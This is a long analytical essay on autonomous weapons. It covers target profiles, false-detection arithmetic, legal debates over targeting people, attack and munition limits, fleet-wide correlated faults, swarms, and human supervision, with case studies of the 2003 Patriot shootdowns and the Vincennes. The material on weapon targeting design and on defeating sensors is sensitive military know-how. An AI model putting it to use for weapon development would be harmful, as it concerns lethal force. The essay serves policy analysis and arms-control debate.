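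They also observe that early weapons looked for one category of target, such as incoming projectiles, while newer ones often have a large catalogue of targets. Each added type brings its own false matches. If a weapon looks for five types of vehicle, and each type's profile independently matches 1% of other vehicles by mistake, the weapon will wrongly flag 4.9% of them (1 − 0.99⁵). Among 500 other vehicles, that is about 25 wrong detections, compared with five if the weapon looked for only one type.

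A second sensor can make a target profile stricter or looser, depending on how the weapon combines the two sensors' results. Suppose a radar and a camera each find 95% of tanks and wrongly flag 5% of other vehicles, and their errors are independent. If the weapon requires a detection from both, it finds about 90% of tanks and flags 0.25% of other vehicles. If a detection from either is enough, it finds 99.75% of tanks but flags 9.75% of other vehicles. Among 500 other vehicles, the first rule produces about one wrong detection and the second about 49.

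If both sensors must agree, an enemy can hide a tank by defeating just one of them. Some objects, such as a large digger with a hot engine, could also fool both.

### Weapons that target people

The signals that reveal a soldier, such as body heat, an upright outline and movement, also reveal a child or a nurse. Several manufacturers nevertheless offer weapons that can detect people. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret for guarding borders and bases, can detect a person more than 2 km away. Its maker, DoDAAM, originally built it to fire by itself. After customers asked for safeguards, the company added a lock that an operator has to release.

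The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people, or that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. It struggles to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. This concern extends beyond civilians, because attackers must also spare soldiers who are surrendering, sick or wounded, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire such weapons.

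Kayser and Pletsch's case for a ban is mainly moral. They argue that killing people because they match a simplified representation, without a person making a moral decision about them, violates human dignity. They also fear that biases in facial recognition would put marginalised groups at greater risk. More accurate recognition would weaken the objection about bias, but the objection about dignity would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

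Opponents of a ban argue that existing law already forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who can no longer fight, whatever weapon an army uses. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine might eventually behave better than frightened soldiers, because it does not need to shoot first to protect itself. Supporters of sentry guns can point to places where civilians almost never go, such as a fenced and mined border strip. If almost everyone in the operating area is an enemy soldier, few detections will be civilians, just as few detections were wrong in the area with 10 other vehicles.

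That argument works for civilians but not for wounded soldiers. Suppose a weapon attacks 20 soldiers in a trench and its first shots badly injure six of them. All 20 still match the profile. A smaller operating area will not help, because the soldiers the weapon may attack and those it must spare are in the same trench, and a soldier may move from the first group to the second within seconds. Designers could make the weapon spare anyone who lies still, but unhurt soldiers would soon learn to lie down when they heard it coming.

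A tank crew can be wounded too, so the difference between attacking people and attacking vehicles is one of degree. The ICRC's proposal would still allow an autonomous weapon to kill everyone inside a tank, because its target profile would represent the vehicle. There are practical reasons for the distinction. Civilians seldom travel in tanks, and soldiers can often escape a weapon that attacks only vehicles by leaving their tank, but they have no similar way to avoid matching a profile that represents people.

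States have not settled the dispute. The draft text they considered in August 2026 did not ban targeting people, and it no longer included an earlier provision limiting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. In November, a conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this outcome to American and Russian opposition. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that states agreed only to work by consensus on an instrument whose legal status remains open.

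### What it means to select a target

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on the word "select". Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, examines what the word covers by following NATO's targeting process. Staff start with a large pool of possible targets and narrow it. They locate an object, gather information about it, check how reliable that information is and decide whether the object is a lawful target. Commanders rank the approved targets. Finally, whoever carries out the attack confirms that the object they are about to hit is the one on the list. Selecting a target in this sense takes many decisions, sometimes over weeks.

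Sari argues that no deployed weapon could realistically do all of this at present. People choose the category, build the profile and decide how close a match must be, and the weapon then finds individual objects that fit. When people have already chosen the individual object, as when a crew fires a HARM at a known radar, the weapon does not select a target. Unlike the ICRC, Sari also excludes mines, because they react to whatever sets them off without searching for objects or comparing them with a profile.

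By this reasoning, whether a weapon selects its own target can depend on how it is used. A Brimstone does not select a target when fired at a tank the crew has chosen, but it does when set to search an area for any tank. The Israeli SPICE-250, a guided munition with automatic target recognition, is similar. Its crew normally assigns a particular target to each weapon. The manufacturer, Rafael, has said that users' own rules should determine whether the weapon may attack something else if it cannot find that target. Rafael has also said that it might later add automatic selection of a second target.

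The meaning of "select" affects who has to check the target. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Sari argues that this duty concerns the particular object. Someone who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives may still not know whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry.

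He divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the object's legal status and confirming that this is the object the weapon will hit. With an autonomous weapon, people can determine the legal status of a whole category of objects before launch. The weapon does the confirmation and part of the gathering and assessment.

This is a fairly small task for the Harpy, because the signal it matches defines the category. An image recogniser relies on learned features that usually accompany a tank. These can be poor substitutes for a defining feature, as they were when Shaya's network identified vehicles from the background alone. Sari adds that a weapon that could adjust its own profile after launch would begin to redefine the category that people had approved.

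This analysis conflicts with the position of the ICRC, which holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, and that they must do so before activating the weapon, for every strike it could make in the area while it is active. Sari replies that nobody can verify an object that the weapon has not yet found. He argues that if a machine may never make any part of the legal assessment, every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC itself does not claim. He concludes that a machine may do some or all of the verification if it does it well enough, but that people must take part where they can feasibly do it better.

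Sari is right that a commander cannot inspect an object nobody has found, but the ICRC can reasonably reply that a commander has no need to inspect each object if everything in the area that fits the profile is known to be a lawful target. A commander may be able to know this about missiles approaching a warship in the open ocean. The ICRC wants strict limits on targets, area and time so that commanders can know this.

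Where the commander lacks that knowledge, the recogniser makes the last check, and the value of that check depends on what else is in the area. In the area with 500 other vehicles, slightly more than half of the matches were wrong, so it is hard to see how an army could treat a match there as verification of the target.

Correctly identifying a tank also doesn't show whether civilians are nearby. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and Sari argues that nobody can judge this fully until the weapon has found a specific target. He sees three options. The weapon could send its sensor data to a person to judge, which takes time and needs a working communications link. It could make the judgement itself, which he considers beyond current systems. Or it could abort the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians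 or their property, which requires less sophisticated software but would severely limit the weapon's usefulness. A weapon with a smaller blast would have to abort less often.

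## Limits on munitions and the number of attacks

A commander can choose a smaller warhead, load fewer munitions, or require a person's approval after a set number of attacks. Each of these limits reduces the harm the weapon can do if it picks a wrong target, but doesn't make that mistake less likely. Scharre gives the extreme example of a bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs and a small drone carrying a pistol. If both ran the same faulty software, the bomber could do far more damage.

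An army might have *N* weapons of one type in use. If each weapon can make *k* attacks before a person must approve more, and each attack can kill up to *h* people, a fault in all the weapons could kill up to *N* × *k* × *h* people. Halving any one of these numbers halves the maximum number of deaths.

### When a smaller warhead helps

The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the weight of explosive. A warhead with an eighth of the explosive therefore has about half the blast radius and covers about a quarter of the ground. If bystanders are spread evenly, each attack hits about a quarter as many of them. But the smaller warhead is also more likely to leave the target working, and then the commander has to launch another attack.

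Suppose a large warhead destroys a tank in 90% of attacks and a small one in 50%. With either warhead, 5% of launches hit a civilian car and kill the four people inside. In a town, each attack also hits an average of two bystanders with the large warhead and 0.5 with the small one, while an empty desert has no bystanders.

| Warhead | Launches per tank destroyed | Civilians hit in the town | Civilians hit in the desert |
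|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Small | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The small warhead is better in the town, where most of the people at risk are bystanders. In the desert, the only civilians at risk are those in cars that the weapon mistakes for tanks. A smaller blast doesn't save them, and more launches lead to more of these mistakes.

The small warhead also loses its advantage in the town if it is too weak for the target. If it destroyed a tank in only 20% of attacks, the commander would need about five launches per tank and would hit 3.7 civilians on average, more than with the large warhead. These figures assume that someone can see whether the tank is destroyed. A commander who can't tell may launch several munitions to be sure of destroying it.

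Small warheads also do little to limit total harm if one decision releases many of them, as with a Sensor Fused Weapon, which carries 40.

### A drone with several missiles

Scharre's two hypothetical radar-hunting drones differ only in whether a person approves each attack. The first searches a wide area and, when it finds a radar, sends data about the target to its operator, perhaps with a picture of the radar and its surroundings. Sending this takes little bandwidth. If the operator approves, the drone fires a missile much like a HARM at that radar. The second drone fires without approval, which an army might want if it expected to have no contact with the drone.

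With eight missiles and a faulty seeker, the second drone could make eight wrong attacks in one flight, while the first would probably make one or two. If nobody notices the fault, the ground crew may reload the second drone and send it out again, and it could make eight more.

Eight Harpies carry as many warheads as one autonomous drone armed with eight missiles, but a crew decides on each Harpy launch separately. If it launches them one at a time, it can stop after learning of a mistake. The drone's crew makes a single decision that covers all eight missiles. Most of this difference disappears if the Harpy crew launches all eight at once.

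An approval limit is a compromise between the two drones. The autonomous drone might carry eight missiles but have permission for only two attacks, after which it must contact a person for approval or return to base. The software that counts attacks is simple, so engineers can check it far more thoroughly than the software that recognises radars. But if the enemy jams the radio, the drone can't get approval for more attacks and must return with six unused missiles.

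The defence publisher Janes reports that a US Air Force unit has run experimental tests of Anduril's YFQ-44A, a reusable uncrewed combat aircraft. A reusable aircraft is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, since a person could still approve every attack.

### Patrols before a war

Launching a Harpy amounts to a decision to use force because the crew cannot recover it. A recoverable drone can return if it finds no target, so a commander can send it on patrol before fighting begins. Scharre argues that if the drone is armed and can attack without approval, the commander may have delegated to it the decision to start hostilities as well as the choice of target.

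He thinks states might avoid such patrols in peacetime but could well use them in a crisis. They put no crew at risk, and the drone could react quickly to an attack and defend itself if the enemy jammed its communications. The danger grows with the number of patrols. Ten drones that each fly once a day for 60 days make 600 patrols. If each patrol has a one-in-10,000 chance of an unwanted attack, the chance of at least one is about 6%.

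A single missile could be enough to start a war, so a smaller warhead or magazine does little to reduce this risk. The useful limit is to allow no attacks without human approval. Scharre describes three settings for a drone that loses contact with its operator. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that people have already approved, and defends itself only by jamming or other non-lethal means. A "fail-dangerous" drone may also use limited lethal force in self-defence, and a "fail-deadly" drone may attack new targets as it finds them. Before a war there would normally be no approved targets, so a fail-safe drone could not fire. A fail-dangerous drone still might, if it wrongly classified radar tracking as the start of an attack.

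Commanders can also use an autonomous vehicle without arming it. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes Katrina Manson's account of an accident in June 2025 during a test for Replicator, a Pentagon programme to acquire thousands of drones. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that unlocked the autonomous mode of a drone boat under tow. The boat's software required it to keep 80 metres from every other object, so it sped off while still tied to the towboat, capsizing it. The towboat's captain escaped without serious injury. According to Manson, the people behind Replicator were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. The same fault would have been just as likely on an armed boat and could have done much more harm.

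### Faults that every copy shares

If 100 weapons each have a 1% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, one will fail on average. There is a 37% chance of no failures and a 0.3% chance of five or more. The chance that all 100 fail is one in 10²⁰⁰.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that all 100 weapons share a flaw that makes them all fail. The average is still one failure, but the actual number would be either zero or 100. If each weapon is a drone with eight missiles, 100 failures could mean 800 wrong attacks. Allowing each drone only two attacks before it needs approval would reduce this to 200, although the chance of the flaw would still be 1%.

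Most real weapons fall between these cases. With *n* weapons that each fail with probability *p*, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√( *np*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) ),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the failures of any two weapons. For the 100 weapons it is about 1 if failures are independent (*ρ* = 0) and about 10 if the weapons always fail together (*ρ* = 1). A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 3.3. A commander who looks only at the average number of failures will not see any of this.

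Some faults are more likely to recur than others. Scharre thinks the rare combination of events that led a Patriot to shoot down an American fighter in 2003 would probably not have happened again. But the system could easily have repeated the misidentification that led it to shoot down the British Tornado. The day after the Tornado was lost, another Patriot locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar. Crews then kept their Patriots on standby, which limited further mistakes, but a Patriot still shot down the American fighter.

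Civilian fleets provide more recent examples. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxis froze at once in Wuhan, trapping some passengers for up to two hours, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). The police suspected a system failure. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos of other cars running into some of the stopped ones, though the police reported no injuries. A fault across a fleet can create hundreds of hazards, compared with the single hazard created when a human driver falls ill (The Next Web, 2026).

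The US Navy had a similar failure in May 2025 when it tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Anduril's software. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces a Wall Street Journal report that the boats rejected their inputs and idled. They became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews were still towing them ashore at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned that people could die if the software wasn't fixed.

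The robotaxis and the boats stopped, which is usually what engineers want a faulty machine to do. A shared fault that made weapons attack instead could be far worse. Stopping is not always safe for a weapon, because an air defence system that stops leaves its base unprotected.

### Staggered release

An army can reduce the harm from a shared fault by launching its weapons in batches and checking the results of each batch before launching the next. If 100 weapons share a flaw and the commander launches ten at a time, only ten will fail, provided the commander recognises the problem after the first batch. If the commander has only a 50% chance of recognising it after each batch, about 20 will fail on average. Staggering launches helps much less with independent failures, because one weapon's failure is little evidence that the next will fail. Early batches also give no warning of a fault triggered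 only by conditions that arise later, such as snow.

Staggering the launches is also slow. Ten successive batches of Harpies, each flying for two and a half hours, would take 25 hours, by which time the enemy might have moved its radars or switched them off. Small batches are also easier to shoot down. If the defenders can destroy eight munitions before reloading, 92 of 100 will get through in a single wave, but only 20 will get through in ten waves of ten with time to reload between them.

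### Mixed designs

An army can also buy two designs, so that a flaw in one does not affect the whole fleet. If 50 weapons have one design and 50 another, and each design has an independent 1% chance of a flaw that makes all its copies fail, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.01%, compared with 1% for a single design. But the chance that at least 50 fail almost doubles, from 1% to 1.99%, and the average number of failures is still one. A mixed fleet therefore makes sense for an army that could survive 50 wrong attacks but not 100, and less sense if 50 would already be a catastrophe.

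The calculation also assumes that the two designs have unrelated flaws. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested this assumption for software in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave AI coding agents a specification for a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The agents used various models and three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed a short screening test then ran on the same million random cases. At least two programs failed in 429 of the cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Human programmers had produced the same pattern of shared failures in a 1986 experiment.

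Combining programs still helped. Ron and his colleagues tried every group of three and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 had no failures, so the rest must have averaged about 416 each, slightly more than the average single program. Voting could not help when two of the three programs had the same fault.

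Systems trained on data may also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are large or come from the same company, and calls using several models "not a panacea". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reports that in some cases rerunning the same training method on the same data does little to reduce shared errors, and only more data will help. This evidence is indirect, because target recognisers are not language models. But two manufacturers that train on the same photographs of tanks could easily produce weapons that make the same errors. A radar-guided weapon and a camera-guided one would probably share fewer.

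With a second design, crews must learn the limits of both weapons, and testers must run separate trials for each. UNIDIR also warns that backups can cause accidents, because extra parts add hidden interactions and people take more risks when they feel protected. A commander who trusts a mixed fleet might launch more weapons than before and lose much of the benefit.

### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and divide up tasks. Exchanging information gives faults another way to spread. If one drone wrongly reports a bus as a missile launcher, others may attack it, even if their own recognisers would have rejected the bus as a target. Requiring a second drone to confirm the target, as in Jacques's simulations, would prevent some of these attacks.

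Limiting how many times each drone can attack may not be enough. In a swarm of 50 drones that can each attack once, a single false report could lead to 50 attacks. The commander could limit the swarm to two attacks on any reported target and ten in total until a person approves more. But the drones have to communicate to keep count. If jamming cuts them off from one another, each may act as if the others have not attacked. It is safer to allow only ten drones, chosen before launch, to attack and to use the other 40 only to search. The swarm then cannot exceed ten attacks even if every link fails, though it will be less effective if the enemy shoots down several of those ten.

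Swarms can also react to an enemy's machines in ways that neither side expected. Scharre compares this with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 10% in minutes. Investigators disagree about the cause, but automated trading programs at least made the fall worse. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices drop too quickly, and on one day in August 2015 more than 1,000 of them tripped. A limit on a swarm's attacks works in a similar way, but unlike a circuit breaker, which stops everyone's trading, it halts only one side's swarm, and the enemy's may keep attacking.

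Armies also need people to monitor a swarm and approve further attacks. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that in a naval exercise, staff on shore coordinated the engagement and nobody at platform level was dedicated to coordinating robotic systems.

### Approval limits in a large attack

Weapons that usually reach their limits at different times may all reach them together in a large battle. Waymo's robotaxis had this problem in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action. According to The Next Web, the cars sent so many requests for remote staff to confirm what they should do that the system was overwhelmed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes how the cars, which normally proceed after receiving advice, stopped where they were during the blackout. If 100 drones sent requests for approval to five officers at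 the same moment, and each request took a minute, the last drone would wait 20 minutes, burning fuel it could have used for searching.

Loading fewer missiles also means that a drone spends more of its time travelling. A drone with two missiles needs four flights to attack eight radars. If the area is two hours from base, it will spend 16 hours travelling, compared with four hours for a drone that carries eight missiles.

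Delays matter most in air defence. More than 30 countries have bought defensive weapons with a supervised autonomous mode, according to Scharre, because a large missile or rocket attack could overwhelm crews who had to approve each shot. Suppose 20 missiles approach a ship over one minute and the ship fires two interceptors at each. If the ship needed the crew's approval to continue after every ten launches, it would have to stop three times. If each approval took ten seconds, the ship could not fire for half of that minute, while about ten missiles arrived. An enemy who knew the limit could also send cheap decoys first to use up the launches.

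The captain could raise the limit to 40 when a large attack seems likely and lower it afterwards. During the attack, the safety of nearby friendly aircraft would then depend on a narrow target profile and on the crew spotting a mistaken launch in time to stop the next one.

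## Human supervision as a substitute for tighter limits

The crew can stop a second mistaken launch only if they notice the first and react before the weapon fires again. If launches are slow enough for this, the captain can allow a broader target profile or more launches than would be wise for an unsupervised weapon. If the weapon fires faster than the crew can react, the captain needs to set limits as tight as they would be without supervision.

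### How much harm comes before the stop

Multiplying the rate of attack by the supervisor's delay gives the number of wrong attacks a faulty weapon can make before the supervisor stops it. A weapon that attacks every 5 seconds makes about six during a 30-second delay. If it carries 20 missiles, the supervisor can prevent it from firing the other 14, but if it carries only four, it will have fired them all before the supervisor can act.

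Before a faulty weapon can be stopped, the operator has to see that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide to intervene and send a command. Suppose these steps take 15, 8, 5 and 2 seconds, a total delay of 30 seconds. A faster radio could save at most 2 seconds, while a display that made the fault obvious might save 10 and prevent two attacks. Slowing the weapon to one attack a minute would also help, because the operator could then stop it before it attacked again.

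To prevent that first attack, the supervisor has to spot the mistake before the weapon fires. Scharre points out that supervisors often learn of a failure only after it has happened. Designers could make the weapon signal each target and wait ten seconds for a veto, but this helps only if the operator can check the target in that time.

A commander can compare this kind of supervision with a limit on area. If a supervisor prevents a share *q* of false attacks, the false attack rate falls from *a* to (1 − *q*)*a*, and the commander can allow an area 1/(1 − *q*) times as large at the same risk. With *a* = 0.01 per square km, an unsupervised weapon could search only about 5 square km before the chance of a false attack reached 5%. With a supervisor who prevented 80% of false attacks, it could search about 25 square km at the same risk. But if the supervisor was tired and prevented only 20%,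 the chance of a false attack over those 25 square km would be 18%.

Commanders will seldom know *q* well. Real mistakes are rare, and crews in an exercise are expecting the examiners to set traps.

### Why Phalanx can act so fast

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy and several other navies mount on ships as a last defence against missiles. Current versions fire about 75 rounds a second from a magazine of roughly 1,550, so continuous fire would empty it in about 20 seconds. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers the last 2 km in under seven seconds. A crew that had to approve each target would often be too late, so navies let Phalanx detect, track and fire by itself while a sailor watches and can switch it off.

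A sailor with a 30-second delay could not stop even one mistaken burst. The gun's speed is acceptable mainly because of its other features. It fires at objects approaching the ship fast on a path that would bring them close, and few harmless things do that. It reaches only a mile or two. Its operators are on the same ship, so they need no radio link to it and usually know which aircraft are nearby. They can also leave it switched off until they expect an attack. Deciding when to switch it on is probably the most valuable part of their supervision, because they can do it without hurrying.

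Mistakes still happen. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff to confuse an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot defends a much larger volume of air. A typical battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

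*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, argues that this logic suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which operates at lower altitudes, where objects are much easier to confuse with one another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. It reversed that instruction after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

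During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews' task was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no orders to attack aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

Late on 22 March (early on 23 March local time), a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent a coded radio challenge, or IFF (identification friend or foe), and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names the two men killed as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator. Scharre writes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had approved the shot.

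The British board of inquiry found many causes besides the overly broad target profile. Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises them:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The airmen therefore had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF.
- The battery could check the encrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used.
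- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw less of what was happening in the air around them.
- The planners who wrote the route back to base had not allowed for where the Patriots were.
- The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The board thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

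Commanders now wanted a second check before any shot, so they had crews put their launchers on standby. Patriot could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back from a bombing mission over Baghdad. UPI (2003) reported that one of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White, had told his family in his last email that avoiding American Patriots was among his main concerns. Near Karbala, Patriot warned of an incoming ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so Patriot fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor destroyed White's aircraft and killed him.

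Accounts differ on what Patriot had detected. Hawley and Scharre write that there was no ballistic missile and that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. In Hawley's view, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, searched for the supposed missile and found White's jet. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, says that Patriot misclassified the jet itself as a ballistic missile. It adds that an early-warning aircraft was already reporting the two jets as friendly, but the Patriot operator had not looked at this information. If CNA is right, a check against other radars' tracks could have corrected the error. On Hawley's account, such a check might have exposed the false track, but identifying White correctly would not have been enough to protect him.

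On either account, people could have prevented the launch but didn't, because they misunderstood or forgot what their order would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not blame them either, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database.

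The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and almost certainly stopped at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, only about one per 20,000 sorties, but 18% of its 11 engagements.

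The board found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" because air defence systems shared so little information. It also thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended fixing IFF, setting up safe return corridors, sharing more information and giving operators more control.

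The Air Force had already gone further after White's death, barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers authorised the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so in Hawley's view the rule took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, there were no more missiles to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

The Army also added oversight of engagement decisions and began teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and Hawley reports that crews still made the same kinds of mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script.

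Scharre views supervision more favourably. He argues that although people failed to prevent either shootdown, they could see that something was wrong and stop the batteries from firing again.

### The Vincennes

In the Tornado case, a person accepted a machine's mistake, but when USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, the mistake was the crew's, not the machine's. The cruiser carried Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced aircraft-tracking system. It was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used.

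The data Aegis recorded showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members told the captain that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, he ordered his crew to fire.

Navy investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. They mostly blamed stress and the crew's tendency to fit what they saw to the attack they expected. The displays made this easier because the large screens did not show altitude. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare successive readings on a small screen.

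Giving a person the final decision did not protect the airliner, because the person had the wrong information. Software that took account of the aircraft's climb and its civilian transponder code might not have fired.

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines the Vincennes and Patriot cases and the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. The problem has persisted through several generations of equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many causes, including the stress of a Houthi drone and missile attack that came earlier than the crew expected.

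### Boredom, speed and opacity

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. In experiments in the 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues asked people to monitor a simulated flight, and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid did worse at monitoring than people without it. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its bad advice even when other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

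The Patriot evidence comes from only a few incidents, but it involves trained crews in a real war. According to Scharre, an Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Hawley adds that long periods without a failure make operators complacent, so they can become worse at supervising a machine as it becomes more reliable. Suppose a recogniser misidentifies one object in 100 and its operator catches 80% of the mistakes, so that one mistake per 500 objects gets through. Engineers then cut the error rate to one in 400, but the operator, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches only 10%. About one mistake per 440 objects now gets through, slightly more than before.

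Boredom weakens supervision even when the operator does not trust the machine. After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists have known since Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s that people watching for rare signals miss more of them after about half an hour. Short shifts help. Fake targets might too, but a crew used to them could mistake a real target for a test. Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect anyone to stay highly vigilant for long while nothing happens.

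Speed makes this worse, because an operator who has not been following events must first catch up. If a crew needs 40 seconds to understand the situation and has a minute to decide, 20 seconds remain for checking the target. Against a missile twice as fast, the crew would have only 30 seconds and would have to decide before they understood the situation. Operators who rarely control a system by hand also lose the skill, so they may be slow even when they know what to do.

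Finally, an operator can overrule a machine only if they have some way to tell that it is wrong. A symbol for an anti-radiation missile does not show how closely the object matched the profile or what else it might be. A camera image would help, but a crew looking at a radar track may have little information beyond the computer's interpretation. Hawley also complains that Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement, short of stopping it.

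Training can reduce these problems. Hawley wants crews to practise difficult cases until they know from experience when to trust the system. Before 2003, he says, they mostly learned drills by rote. Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, recommends exercises that also measure how the system performs, so that operators do not overrate it. Too little trust is also dangerous, because a crew that keeps interfering during a mass missile attack may let some missiles through.

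Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. A commander with such a crew should therefore set the same limits as for an unsupervised weapon.

### When the link fails

Phalanx operators are on board the ship, but a drone's operator may be hundreds of kilometres away. If the link to the operator fails, every limit the commander loosened because of the supervisor becomes too loose. In the earlier example, a good supervisor justified a search area of 25 square km instead of 5. Losing the link for the whole search would raise the chance of a false attack from about 5% to 22%.

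Lewis notes that misunderstandings are common in military operations and that people usually clear them up by continuing to talk. A weapon out of contact cannot receive such corrections, which Lewis thinks could lead to unintended escalation between states. The Tornado case shows that poor communications can impair even a crewed weapon, since the battery's operators knew too little about friendly aircraft nearby.

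A weapon also has to detect that it has lost contact. Designers can make it check for a regular encrypted signal from its operator and hold its fire if none arrives for, say, 10 seconds. A weapon that attacks every 5 seconds could then make about two attacks after the link failed. A shorter time limit would be safer, but brief interference would interrupt the weapon more often.

What a weapon should do after losing contact with its human supervisor depends on the weapon and its task. The simplest response is to stop attacking. This suits a ground vehicle that can park, but a flying weapon still has to come down somewhere. An enemy who learns that jamming stops the weapon will also keep jamming. Not firing can also lead to deaths. In February 1991, a software fault prevented a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, from engaging a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers.

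A reusable drone can return to base so that it and its unfired missiles can be used again, but most loitering munitions are not built to return. A returning drone has to find its way, perhaps without satellite signals, and its own side must recognise it. The Patriot crew shot down the Tornado as it flew home with a broken IFF. A drone whose radio equipment had failed could face the same danger, so planners should set aside a return corridor and tell the air defence crews about it.

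The weapon can also continue within preset limits. This preserves most of its military value, but makes sense only if the commander would have launched an unsupervised weapon with those limits. A commander could therefore set two sets of limits before launch. With a working link, the drone might search 25 square km for any armoured vehicle. Without one, it might search only 5 square km, attack only air defence radars and return after 20 minutes.

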